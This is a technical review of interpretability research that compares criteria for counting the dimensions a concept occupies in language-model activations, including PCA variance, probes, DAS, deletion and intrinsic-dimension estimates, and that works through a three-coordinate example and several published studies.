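Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to add up token lengths to track its position in the line. They found that it represents this running character count on low-dimensional curved manifolds, which are smooth shapes that look flat close up. A character count can take many more values than a day of the week, but it is still a single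 number, so one coordinate is enough to give a position on such a curve.

The flat directions still matter for deciding whether to break the line. Attention heads "twist" the curve to estimate how many characters remain before the edge. The model arranges its estimates at right angles to each other, so that a straight boundary can separate breaking the line from continuing. For example, if one direction held the remaining space and a perpendicular one held the length of the next word, the line where the two are equal would separate words that fit from words that don't. A single direction holding only one of these numbers would not be enough. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with interventions. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count, which they compare to visual illusions.

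*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) repeated part of this analysis on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained linear probes for the count at each layer, averaged the activations for each count and applied PCA to the averages. The averages lay on a helix-like curve in the first three principal components. As the count increased, the curve rotated in two of the components and rose almost steadily in the third.

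A helix has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but a projection must keep all three directions to preserve it. With only the two rotating components, counts a full turn apart would land on the same point. With only the third, neighbouring counts would be harder to tell apart, as weekdays are on a single tilted axis. Swapping a one-dimensional projection between two inputs would therefore transfer only part of the information about the count, even though the count is a single number.

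### Steering along a fitted curve

*MAXBENCH* (September 2026) compared curved and flat descriptions of a concept by how well each one steers a model. Appapogu and colleagues tested ten methods on six concepts and four models. For ordered concepts, such as days and years, they averaged the activations for each value, used PCA to project the averages into a low-dimensional subspace, and fitted a cubic spline through them. They closed the curve into a loop for days of the week. To steer, they moved activations towards random positions on the curve, including positions between two values.

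The researchers' procedure for fitting curves needs the values to have an order, so they didn't use it for concepts such as animals or countries. Where they could use it, curves were competitive with the best methods, but no method consistently beat asking for the concept in the prompt. This result gives little reason to prefer a curve over a flat subspace with a suitable offset, at least for steering. Fitting a curve doesn't avoid the choice of rank either, because a researcher first has to decide how many principal components to keep.

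### Profiles across layers

Most published estimates for language models concern whole layers rather than single concepts. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) used the Levina–Bickel estimator, TwoNN and Gride to estimate the intrinsic dimension at each layer of 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. They took the activation at the last token of each prompt, where the model gives its answer. In the outputs of the layers' feed-forward blocks, the dimension rose through the early layers, peaked and then fell. In most models, the peak was close to the layer where converting the activations into word predictions began to give a confident answer. The dimension of the full activations, to which each block adds its output, changed more gradually, so the pattern across layers depends on where in a layer the researcher measures.

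Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, used all the tokens of a single prompt as the cloud of points. They analysed 2,244 prompts of 1,024 tokens each and again found a peak in intrinsic dimension in the early to middle layers. Shuffling the tokens of a prompt raised the peak, whereas Cheng and colleagues, in a 2025 study of the last tokens of many prompts, had found that shuffling lowered the dimension. These results don't contradict each other, because the first study measured the dimension of tokens within a text and the second that of texts within a dataset.

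*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) found an intrinsic dimension of 1% to 3% of the length of the activations in six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. For activations of length 768, this would be about 8 to 23.

Different estimators also disagree on the same activations. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva et al., 2025) compared persistent homology, Levina–Bickel, TwoNN and TLE, an estimator for small neighbourhoods, on texts represented by three language models. All pairwise correlations were above 0.45, and TwoNN deviated most from the rest. At a correlation of 0.45, one estimate explains only about 20% of the variation in the other. Two estimators could also correlate perfectly while one gave twice the value of the other. Values from different estimators should therefore not be compared, and neither should values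 from the same estimator at different scales.

Pedashenko and colleagues also compared intrinsic and linear dimension. The intrinsic dimension of a text was typically about 10. Across texts, it correlated most strongly with the variance explained by the first 60 or so principal components, which they take to suggest a linear dimension of about 60. This inference is indirect, because the rank at which a correlation peaks isn't a count of the directions a text occupies. Still, one would expect a curved cloud to have a higher linear than intrinsic dimension, and keeping only 10 principal components because the intrinsic dimension is about 10 would probably lose much of the structure.

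### Rising estimates and a dimension that cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the layer profiles don't show intrinsic dimension at all. Most network layers are Lipschitz maps, which can stretch the distance between two points by at most a fixed factor. Such a map can't raise the dimension of a set of points, for example by turning a line into a sheet. The true dimension of a layer's activations therefore can't be higher than that of the layer before, yet estimates usually rise through the early layers. A constant bias can't explain this, because it wouldn't reverse the direction of change between layers. In the image network ResNet-34, the estimates rose even within single classes of images.

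The theorem concerns the exact dimension, at infinitely small distances, while the estimates describe a finite scale. For example, if 1,000 points lie on a strip of length 1 and width 0.0001, neighbours are about 0.001 apart along the strip, ten times its width, so an estimator gives about 1. If the next layer stretches the width by a factor of 10,000, the strip becomes a square and the estimate rises to about 2, although the true dimension is 2 in both cases. A rise in the estimate across layers can therefore mean that a layer amplified variation that was previously too small to detect. The rise is informative about the soft directions that Facco and colleagues wanted to count, but it isn't evidence that the layer created new coordinates.

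The theorem also applies to a layer's activations as a whole, but studies of language models often use only the last token's activation. Each layer computes this from the previous layer's activations for all the tokens, so the last token can gain information from the others. For this case, Schulte and Rügamer argue separately that because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length, the possible activations are isolated points and their exact dimension is 0 in every layer. Any positive estimate for a language model must therefore describe how the points are spread at some scale.

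To find out what drives the estimates, they recorded activations for 10,000 passages in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Through the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushes their ratio towards 1. For example, if the near distance r₁ grows from 10 to 20 and the far distance r₂ from 12 to 22, their ratio μ falls from 1.2 to 1.1, and the local estimate almost doubles, from 5.5 to 10.5. The number of dimensions in the activations can't be the cause, since it is 4,096 in every layer of all three models. The average angle between activations changed little, but the activations moved further from the origin.

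The profiles closely matched a simpler quantity, the entropy of the eigenvalues, which is high when variance is spread over many directions and low when a few directions hold most of it. For eigenvalues of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the shares of the variance are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy is 1.09. The exponential of the entropy, about 3.0, is an effective number of directions, as is the participation ratio, which is 2.4 for the same eigenvalues. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the profiles are better interpreted as changes in how variance is distributed across linear directions, and they recommend reporting entropy alongside the estimates. The match is a correlation across layers, so it doesn't prove that the spread of variance causes the estimates to change. Even so, a peak in a layer profile is no reason to give a particular concept more dimensions at that layer.

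## Why the criteria give different numbers for the same concept

The criteria measure different things, so they would give different numbers even with unlimited data and sensible thresholds. A concept with three coordinates and a known effect on the output is enough to show this.

### A concept with three coordinates

Suppose the contrast differences for a concept have three independent coordinates, each with a bell-shaped distribution:

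| Coordinate | Mean | Standard deviation | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 0.5 | x₁ |
| x₂ | 0 | 3 | none |
| x₃ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 8x₃ |

The concept changes the network's output by x₁ + 8x₃. On average, this is 6, of which x₁ contributes 2 and x₃ contributes 4.

The spread of a coordinate around zero is its squared mean plus its variance, which gives 4.25 for x₁, 9 for x₂ and 0.26 for x₃. A 90% variance rule therefore keeps x₂ and x₁, which together account for 98% of the spread, but drops x₃, which produces two thirds of the effect on the output.

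Uncentred PCA does better here because its components don't have to line up with the axes. The means of x₁ and x₃ are both positive, so the second component points along (0.97, 0, 0.23), 13 degrees away from x₁, which is enough to keep 97% of the average effect. With centring, the variances are 0.25, 9 and 0.01, so x₂ alone holds 97% of the total, and the rule keeps only that dimension, which has no effect on the output.

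A researcher can train a probe on the differences by reversing the sign of half of them and having it predict which ones are reversed. The means of x₁ and x₃ are four and five standard deviations above zero, so the sign of either coordinate gives the right answer more than 99.99% of the time. One dimension is therefore enough. But if the researcher adds coordinates in order of their spread, x₂ comes first and gives only 50% accuracy, so the probe's accuracy levels off at two dimensions.

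Deleting x₁ alone lowers the average effect on the output from 6 to 4, deleting x₃ alone lowers it to 2, and deleting both removes it. Deleting the single direction (1, 0, 8) also removes the whole effect for every pair, because the effect is the dot product of the pair's difference with that vector. For the same reason, swapping the component along this direction between two inputs transfers the whole effect.

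This rank-1 deletion removes the concept's effect on the output, but the concept remains easy to read. Along the direction (8, 0, −1), the mean of the differences is still 3.9 standard deviations from zero, so a refitted probe is right more than 99.99% of the time. To stop a linear probe, the researcher has to use a different rank-1 deletion, which removes the mean difference. The mean difference points along (4, 0, 1). Deleting it makes the average effect on the output zero, but the output still varies from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of 1.17, up from 0.94 before the deletion.

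The estimated intrinsic dimension depends on the distance between the points being compared. Between neighbours much less than 0.1 apart, the differences vary in all three coordinates, so the estimate is 3. At distances between 0.5 and 3, the cloud looks like a thick line along x₂, and the estimate is close to 1. With 1,000 pairs, nearest neighbours in the middle of the cloud are about 0.08 apart, so even the estimate at the smallest distances would not be exactly 3. With 100,000 pairs, they are about 0.02 apart, so the estimate would be closer to 3.

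| Criterion | Dimensions | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the spread, uncentred | 2 | x₂ and x₁ |
| 90% of the variance, centred | 1 | x₂ |
| Probe, best coordinate first | 1 | x₁ or x₃ |
| Probe, coordinates ordered by spread | 2 | x₂ and x₁ |
| Deleting whole coordinates until the effect is gone | 2 | x₁ and x₃ |
| Deleting or swapping any direction | 1 | (1, 0, 8) |
| Intrinsic dimension, fine scale | 3 | all |
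| Intrinsic dimension, coarse scale | about 1 | x₂ |

One reason the criteria disagree is that a variable's variance doesn't determine how much it affects the output. The output depends strongly on x₃, which hardly varies, and not at all on x₂, which varies most.

Another cause is redundancy. Both x₁ and x₃ carry the concept, and the output uses both, but a probe needs only one. The fewest dimensions from which the concept can be read is therefore one, but a researcher has to delete two coordinates to remove the concept's effect on the output.

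The count also depends on which subspaces the method may choose from. Some methods can only pick whole units, such as neurons, attention heads, principal components or the entries of a sparse autoencoder. Others, such as DAS and LEACE, can pick any direction, and usually need fewer. If the output is m linear functions of the activation, it depends on at most m directions, no matter how many neurons contribute. This bound can fail when the later layers are nonlinear. For example, the single output x₁² + x₃² depends on two directions, so deleting any one direction leaves part of it, even if the method can choose freely.

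### Equal use, unequal variance

Nobody has a formula like x₁ + 8x₃ for a large network, but researchers can train small networks on features they chose. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network on inputs of 32 zeros and ones. The network had to output an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard feature, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. After training, it computed both perfectly on held-out data. The two features have the same role in the second-to-last layer, because the last layer computes a separate output for each as a linear function of that layer's activations.

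In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly the layer represented each feature by predicting the layer's activations from the feature's value. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one around 5%, so a ranking by variance would make the easy feature look about ten times as important.

PCA reproduces this distortion. When the researchers kept only the top two principal components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature, but it stayed at chance on the hard feature until they kept at least four. The network has only two outputs, so its behaviour depends on at most two directions in this layer, but PCA needed twice as many components to include them. Training the network on more easy features pushed the hard one into even later components.

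To test whether the network used these directions, the researchers predicted the activations with and without a feature, then added multiples of the difference to the network's activations. Moving along the easy feature's direction could flip the network's answer about that feature for every input without changing any answer about the hard one. Moving along the hard feature's direction likewise left answers about the easy one unchanged, except when the changes were extremely large. Smaller changes were enough to flip the hard feature, because the activations for its two values lie closer together. Like x₃ in the three-coordinate example, the hard feature has a small spread and a large effect per unit of distance.

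The gap arose mainly because the network learned the easy feature almost at once and that feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest. The gap narrowed but did not close when the network was trained on the hard feature first.

The other source of the gap was that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, through different intermediate results. The researchers therefore also measured the variance explained by all 16 patterns of the four relevant inputs. With this measure and with the hard feature trained first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance. Replacing the labels "odd" and "even" with the 16 patterns also raises the number of dimensions that the label averages can span from one to as many as 15. The dimension count for the hard feature therefore depends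 on whether it includes the intermediate results.

Common features also explained more variance than rare ones of equal difficulty. For example, a feature present in 10% of the inputs explained less than one present in 50%, although the network output both perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues link this to the more frequent training updates that common features receive, but part of the difference is arithmetic. A yes-or-no feature with frequency p has variance p(1 − p), so if the average activations with and without the feature were equally far apart in both cases, the rare feature would have 36% of the variance of the common one. The same applies to PCA on the activations for any concept that is rare in the sample.

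Hard features don't always have less variance, so a researcher can't correct for these patterns by assuming that they do. In one image task, ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and a moderate amount of dropout, which switches off random units during training, represented the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one.

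A feature's variance can still influence how much later training relies on it, even if it doesn't show how much the current network depends on the feature. When the researchers trained new classifiers on the network's activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature if both were highly predictive.

Interventions solve only part of the problem. Lampinen and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that researchers usually choose which directions to intervene on with PCA, regression or clustering, so they may never test a feature with low variance. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the contributions of others, which makes one of several mechanisms look like the only one. Their extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. A system built this way would use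 information that no simple probe can read. Such computation is too slow for many practical purposes, which may be one reason neural networks tend to use simpler formats.

### Variance and use in language models

The gap between variance and use can be much larger in a language model. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) examined six models from three families. In the final layer of GPT-2, one or two directions hold most of the variance, with a participation ratio of 1.4 in GPT-2 small and 1.17 in GPT-2 medium. A 90% variance rule keeps only one direction in GPT-2 medium.

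But when the researchers kept only the 32-dimensional subspace that holds 99% of the variance, the model's perplexity rose from 29.3 to 269. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A subspace trained to reconstruct the activations as closely as possible gave a perplexity of 362. The researchers concluded that the model's function depends on hundreds of directions in the tail of the spectrum.

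Steering gave similar results. Moving the activations along the eight directions with the most variance changed the output about a fifth as much as moving them along random directions. Directions chosen because the output probabilities are sensitive to them changed the output strongly.

The other two model families, Pythia and Qwen, did not show this gap. Their final layers spread the variance more widely, with participation ratios of 113, 23 and 31, and the directions with the most variance were roughly the same as those that mattered most for the output. How well variance identifies the directions that matter can therefore depend on the model, so researchers have to check it separately for each.

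The same paper tested its method on artificial data with four hidden coordinates in a 512-dimensional space. The method gave a dimension of 4 when the task used all four coordinates. When the task used only two, it gave 3, which is one too many but still below the data's four. An estimator that ignores the task would not be expected to give a lower number in the second case.

Even if we ignore which directions the model uses, the directions with the most variance can represent a different concept from the one being studied. Yuan and Su searched for a subspace of reasoning concepts shared by prose, code and mathematical notation, and report that the leading principal components of the activations mostly reflect the format of the text. They also built a control subspace from the averages for the six formats, which span at most five dimensions. It reflected the format well, with a score of about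 0.63, but did not reflect the reasoning concept at all. The reasoning and control subspaces come from the same activations and differ only in the labels used for averaging.

### Answer correctness in eleven models

Cho and colleagues measured one concept, whether an answer is correct, with probes, DAS, deletion and an estimator of intrinsic dimension. They used 11 language models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, each with correct and incorrect answers. The models read these answers instead of writing their own, and the researchers recorded the activation at the last token. At the best layer of each model, a linear probe separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97.

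In the PLS sweep, the score peaked at 2 to 8 components in every model and then fell. In GPT-2, the score was 0.718 with one component, 0.758 with three and 0.621 with 32. In Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, it fell only from 0.951 with two components to 0.939 with 32. Cho and colleagues conclude that correctness is "2–8 dimensional". They argue that extra dimensions would do no harm if the signal were spread across many directions. But the fall also depends on the number of labelled examples, because extra components can fit noise.

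The cloud of activations as a whole had a higher dimension. The Levina–Bickel estimator, applied to correct and incorrect answers together, gave 20 to 55 in early layers and 8 to 12 at the layer where the probe worked best. Cho and colleagues describe correctness as occupying a small part of this 8-to-12-dimensional cloud. But the estimator's result is not directly comparable to a count of straight directions, because a curved cloud with an intrinsic dimension of 10 could span hundreds of them.

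The intrinsic dimension was also only weakly related to correctness. Across models and layers, it explained 18% of the variation in probe scores. Scoring each answer by the local intrinsic dimension around its activation gave an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.58.

For five of the models, the researchers also ran DAS and two kinds of deletion. The following table gives the best k for PLS and for DAS, the scores at k = 1 and at the best k, and the scores after each deletion:

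| Model | PLS: best k | PLS: k = 1, best | DAS: best k | DAS: k = 1, best | After deleting one direction | After 32 rounds of iterative removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3 | 0.718, 0.758 | 5 | 0.751, 0.762 | 0.482 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Large | 3 | 0.750, 0.791 | 1 | 0.784, 0.784 | 0.505 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 0.887, 0.919 | 3 | 0.943, 0.944 | 0.479 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 0.860, 0.902 | 3 | 0.924, 0.927 | 0.498 | 0.72 |
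| Qwen2-7B | 5 | 0.828, 0.896 | 3 | 0.909, 0.916 | 0.505 | 0.75 |

For Qwen2-7B, the possible answers are therefore 1, 3, 5, about 10 and more than 32.

RLACE, which searches for the direction whose removal hurts a linear classifier most, brought detection down to chance by removing a single direction, but 32 rounds of iterative removal did not. As with the parts of speech in BERT, this is because a probe's direction usually isn't the difference in means.

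Overfitting probably made this worse. The first probe on GPT-2 had an AUROC of 1.00 on its training data, but probes on the intact activations scored only about 0.77 on held-out questions. The first probe's direction must have been partly fitted to noise, so deleting it wasted part of that round. After 32 rounds, the remaining score depends as much on how well the probes estimated their directions as on how many directions carry correctness.

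The choice of direction can matter more than the number of directions. LDA gives only one direction for a binary concept, and the first PLS component is also a single direction. Yet the PLS component scored higher than LDA in all nine models that Cho and colleagues compared, for example 0.719 against 0.549 in GPT-2. They suggest that having only one direction keeps LDA from expressing structure in several dimensions, but that can't explain this difference. LDA has to estimate how thousands of coordinates vary together within each class, which is hard with so few examples.

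### Whether alignment search bounds the rank

Cho and colleagues argue that only DAS puts an upper bound on the number of dimensions that correctness causally occupies. Steering adds one direction, so its success doesn't show how many others matter. Deleting one direction is always enough to remove a binary concept linearly, so its success doesn't show whether the mechanism has one dimension or eight. DAS tests each number of dimensions k, and its scores peak at k between 1 and 5. They conclude that the causal effect fits in at most five dimensions.

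Their argument about steering and deletion is sound, and they are unusually careful to separate the claims that each method supports. Their argument for DAS has a gap, because the score comes from a classifier they trained to read correctness, not from the model's behaviour. According to the appendix, the search ran on stored activations without loading a language model, and the training objective rewarded swaps that flip "the classifier prediction". The usual form of DAS runs the swapped activations through the model's remaining layers, which this search didn't do. The experiment is therefore another probe sweep with a different training objective.

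The nearly flat curves fit this reading. Going from k = 1 to the best k raised the score by 0.011 in GPT-2, by 0.007 or less in three other models, and not at all in GPT-2 Large. In the PLS sweep on the same models, the standard deviation across folds was 0.011 to 0.028 at the best k. With a tolerance of 0.02, the saturation rank for DAS is 1 in all five models. A linear classifier for a yes-or-no label uses a single direction, so if the classifier was linear, we would expect a saturation rank of 1 whether the network uses the concept in 1, 8 or 100 dimensions.

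The single direction that DAS found also scored higher than the best PLS subspace in the three larger models, and scored within 0.007 of it in the two versions of GPT-2. This supports the view that the extra PLS components help estimate one direction.

Running the search on the model's real output would make the score causal, but it wouldn't give the bound Cho and colleagues want. In the three-coordinate example, a free search finds one direction, (1, 0, 8), although the output combines two coordinates. A sweep on real outputs therefore gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest subspace that can change the behaviour, but not on the number of dimensions the network uses.

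Only the study's steering experiment measures what the models write. The researchers added the probe's direction to Qwen2-7B's activations while the model answered 617 held-out questions. The error rate fell from 0.61 at the most negative steering strength to 0.52 at the most positive, a difference of 9.1 percentage points. Random directions changed it by 0.8 points, and directions at right angles to the probe's changed it by 0.3.

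The effect in the other five models was between 2.8 and 10.0 points. It was smallest in Gemma-2-2B, where the control directions had effects at least as large, moving the error rate by 3.1 and 4.5 points in the opposite direction. The scoring was also crude, since an answer counted as correct if it shared more words with the correct reference answers than with the incorrect ones. In a separate experiment, this kind of scoring often gave different results from a language model's judgement. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that the direction influences answers in some of the models, but none of it concerns the number of dimensions.

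### The same concept in different data and positions

The same criterion can also give different numbers on different data. Cho and colleagues repeated the PLS sweep for Qwen2-7B on four sets of questions. The best k was 12 for TruthfulQA, 3 for the science questions of SciQ, 5 for the fact-checking claims of FEVER and 2 for CommonsenseQA. Their main sweep had given 5 for the same model on TruthfulQA. In the second sweep on TruthfulQA, k = 5 scored 0.918 and k = 12 scored 0.929, a difference smaller than the variation across folds, which was 0.013 to 0.017.

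Different datasets can need different directions for the same concept, even when each needs only a few dimensions. A probe trained on TruthfulQA scored below chance on HaluEval, a set of invented answers, with an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47. A probe trained on HaluEval reached about 0.99 in most models, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the first probe's (cosine 0.08). A linear probe needs only one direction to predict correctness within each dataset, but a subspace that works for both needs at least two. The number of dimensions found for "correctness" therefore depends on which kinds of correctness the sample includes.

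The result may also depend on whether the model reads or writes the answer. On multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a detector built from five PLS components had an AUROC of 0.957 for supplied answers and 0.688 for answers Qwen2-7B generated.

Applying the criteria at different positions or layers adds further differences. *Beyond Accuracy* compared the activations of one language model, GLM, just before and just after the marker that opens its reasoning in the same input, and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.645. A study that measures variance before the marker and one that swaps activations after it are therefore examining rather different vectors.

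The choice of layer can matter more than the rank k. In one of Cho and colleagues' models, with k fixed at 5, AUROC went from 0.52 at the first layer to 0.92 at the best one. At the best layer, increasing k from 1 to 5 raised AUROC only from 0.86 to 0.92.

Criteria can also conflict at a single rank. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for a subspace in Llama-3.1 70B that stays similar across layers and contexts while the model infers a concept from examples in its prompt. A permutation test, which compares the real data with shuffled data, gave a rank of 1,180. The researchers then tried ranks of 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048.

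In behavioural tests, corrupting the context and then restoring the activations inside the subspace recovered more performance with every increase in rank, and deleting the subspace also did more damage at higher ranks. However, at 2,048 dimensions, the subspaces from different contexts matched each other much less well, as did those from different layers. The behavioural evidence would therefore support 2,048 dimensions or more, while the loss of consistency is a reason to choose fewer.

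The two results are compatible. Restoring more of an activation brings it closer to the original, so the recovery should keep growing until the subspace fills the whole space. The researchers' interpretation is that the extra directions can help the model in one context without having the same role in another. Their subspaces beat random ones at every rank they tested, so the large advantage supports their choice of directions more than the rank of 1,180, although they cite it as support for that rank.

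### Predicting brain activity with tens or hundreds of dimensions

The largest well-documented gap between the variance and prediction criteria comes from *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (October 2026). Its datasets were recordings from 1,330 electrodes in nine people listening to a podcast, similar recordings from three people watching the film *Cars 2*, and brain scans of eight people listening to stories.

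At each rank, the researchers projected the activations onto the leading directions from reduced-rank regression or PCA, trained a new model to predict the brain responses, and tested it on held-out data. They defined saturation as reaching 99% of the best value. They required weakly, moderately and well predicted recording sites to meet this threshold as separate groups, so a few easy sites could not determine the result.

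Reduced-rank regression needed only tens of dimensions, 1% to 3% of the number in the activations, whereas PCA needed hundreds. The low-rank regression often predicted better than a model that used the whole activation. PCA did not improve prediction in this way, so compression alone can't explain the improvement. The regression probably helps by discarding directions that vary a lot but add only noise to the prediction.

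The strict threshold accounts for part of the gap in ranks. Reduced-rank regression needed fewer dimensions than PCA at every threshold the researchers tried, but its advantage grew as the threshold rose. PCA approaches its best score slowly, so reaching the last few per cent of that score can take many components. The ranks also depend on which recording sites are included. When the researchers stopped excluding groups of sites with almost no predictable signal, the saturation rank for some layers rose by about 1,000.

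The low rank appears to generalize beyond the training sample. The researchers learned a subspace from all participants but one, then trained only the final prediction step on the remaining person. Prediction still came close to its best with tens of dimensions in all three datasets. Subspaces also transferred between datasets, though less efficiently. The loss tended to be larger for pairs of datasets whose principal components transferred badly (a correlation of 0.58), which suggests that differences between the spoken texts caused part of the loss.

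The regression subspace also depends on the type of brain recording it is used to predict. The researchers decoded properties of the words, such as their position in the sentence, from regression and PCA subspaces of equal size to see which properties the regression subspace favoured. These were similar for the two sets of electrode recordings (correlation 0.70), but the properties favoured for the brain scans were different from both (correlations −0.11 and −0.12). The activations came from the same models in all three cases, so changing the prediction target changes which directions the regression selects.

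A direction can belong to the regression subspace only because it correlates with whatever drives the brain response, just as a probe can rely on a feature that merely accompanies a concept. For example, the researchers decoded the speech's volume better from the regression subspace than from the PCA subspace, although the language model had received only a written transcript. They attribute this to features of the text that correlate with loudness.

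The study does not establish why the rank is so low. Brain recordings are coarse, so they may contain only a few dozen dimensions of signal that a language model could predict. The activations may instead lack some of the information in the recordings. If the recordings are the limit, finer recordings of the same people could raise the saturation rank without any change in the language model.
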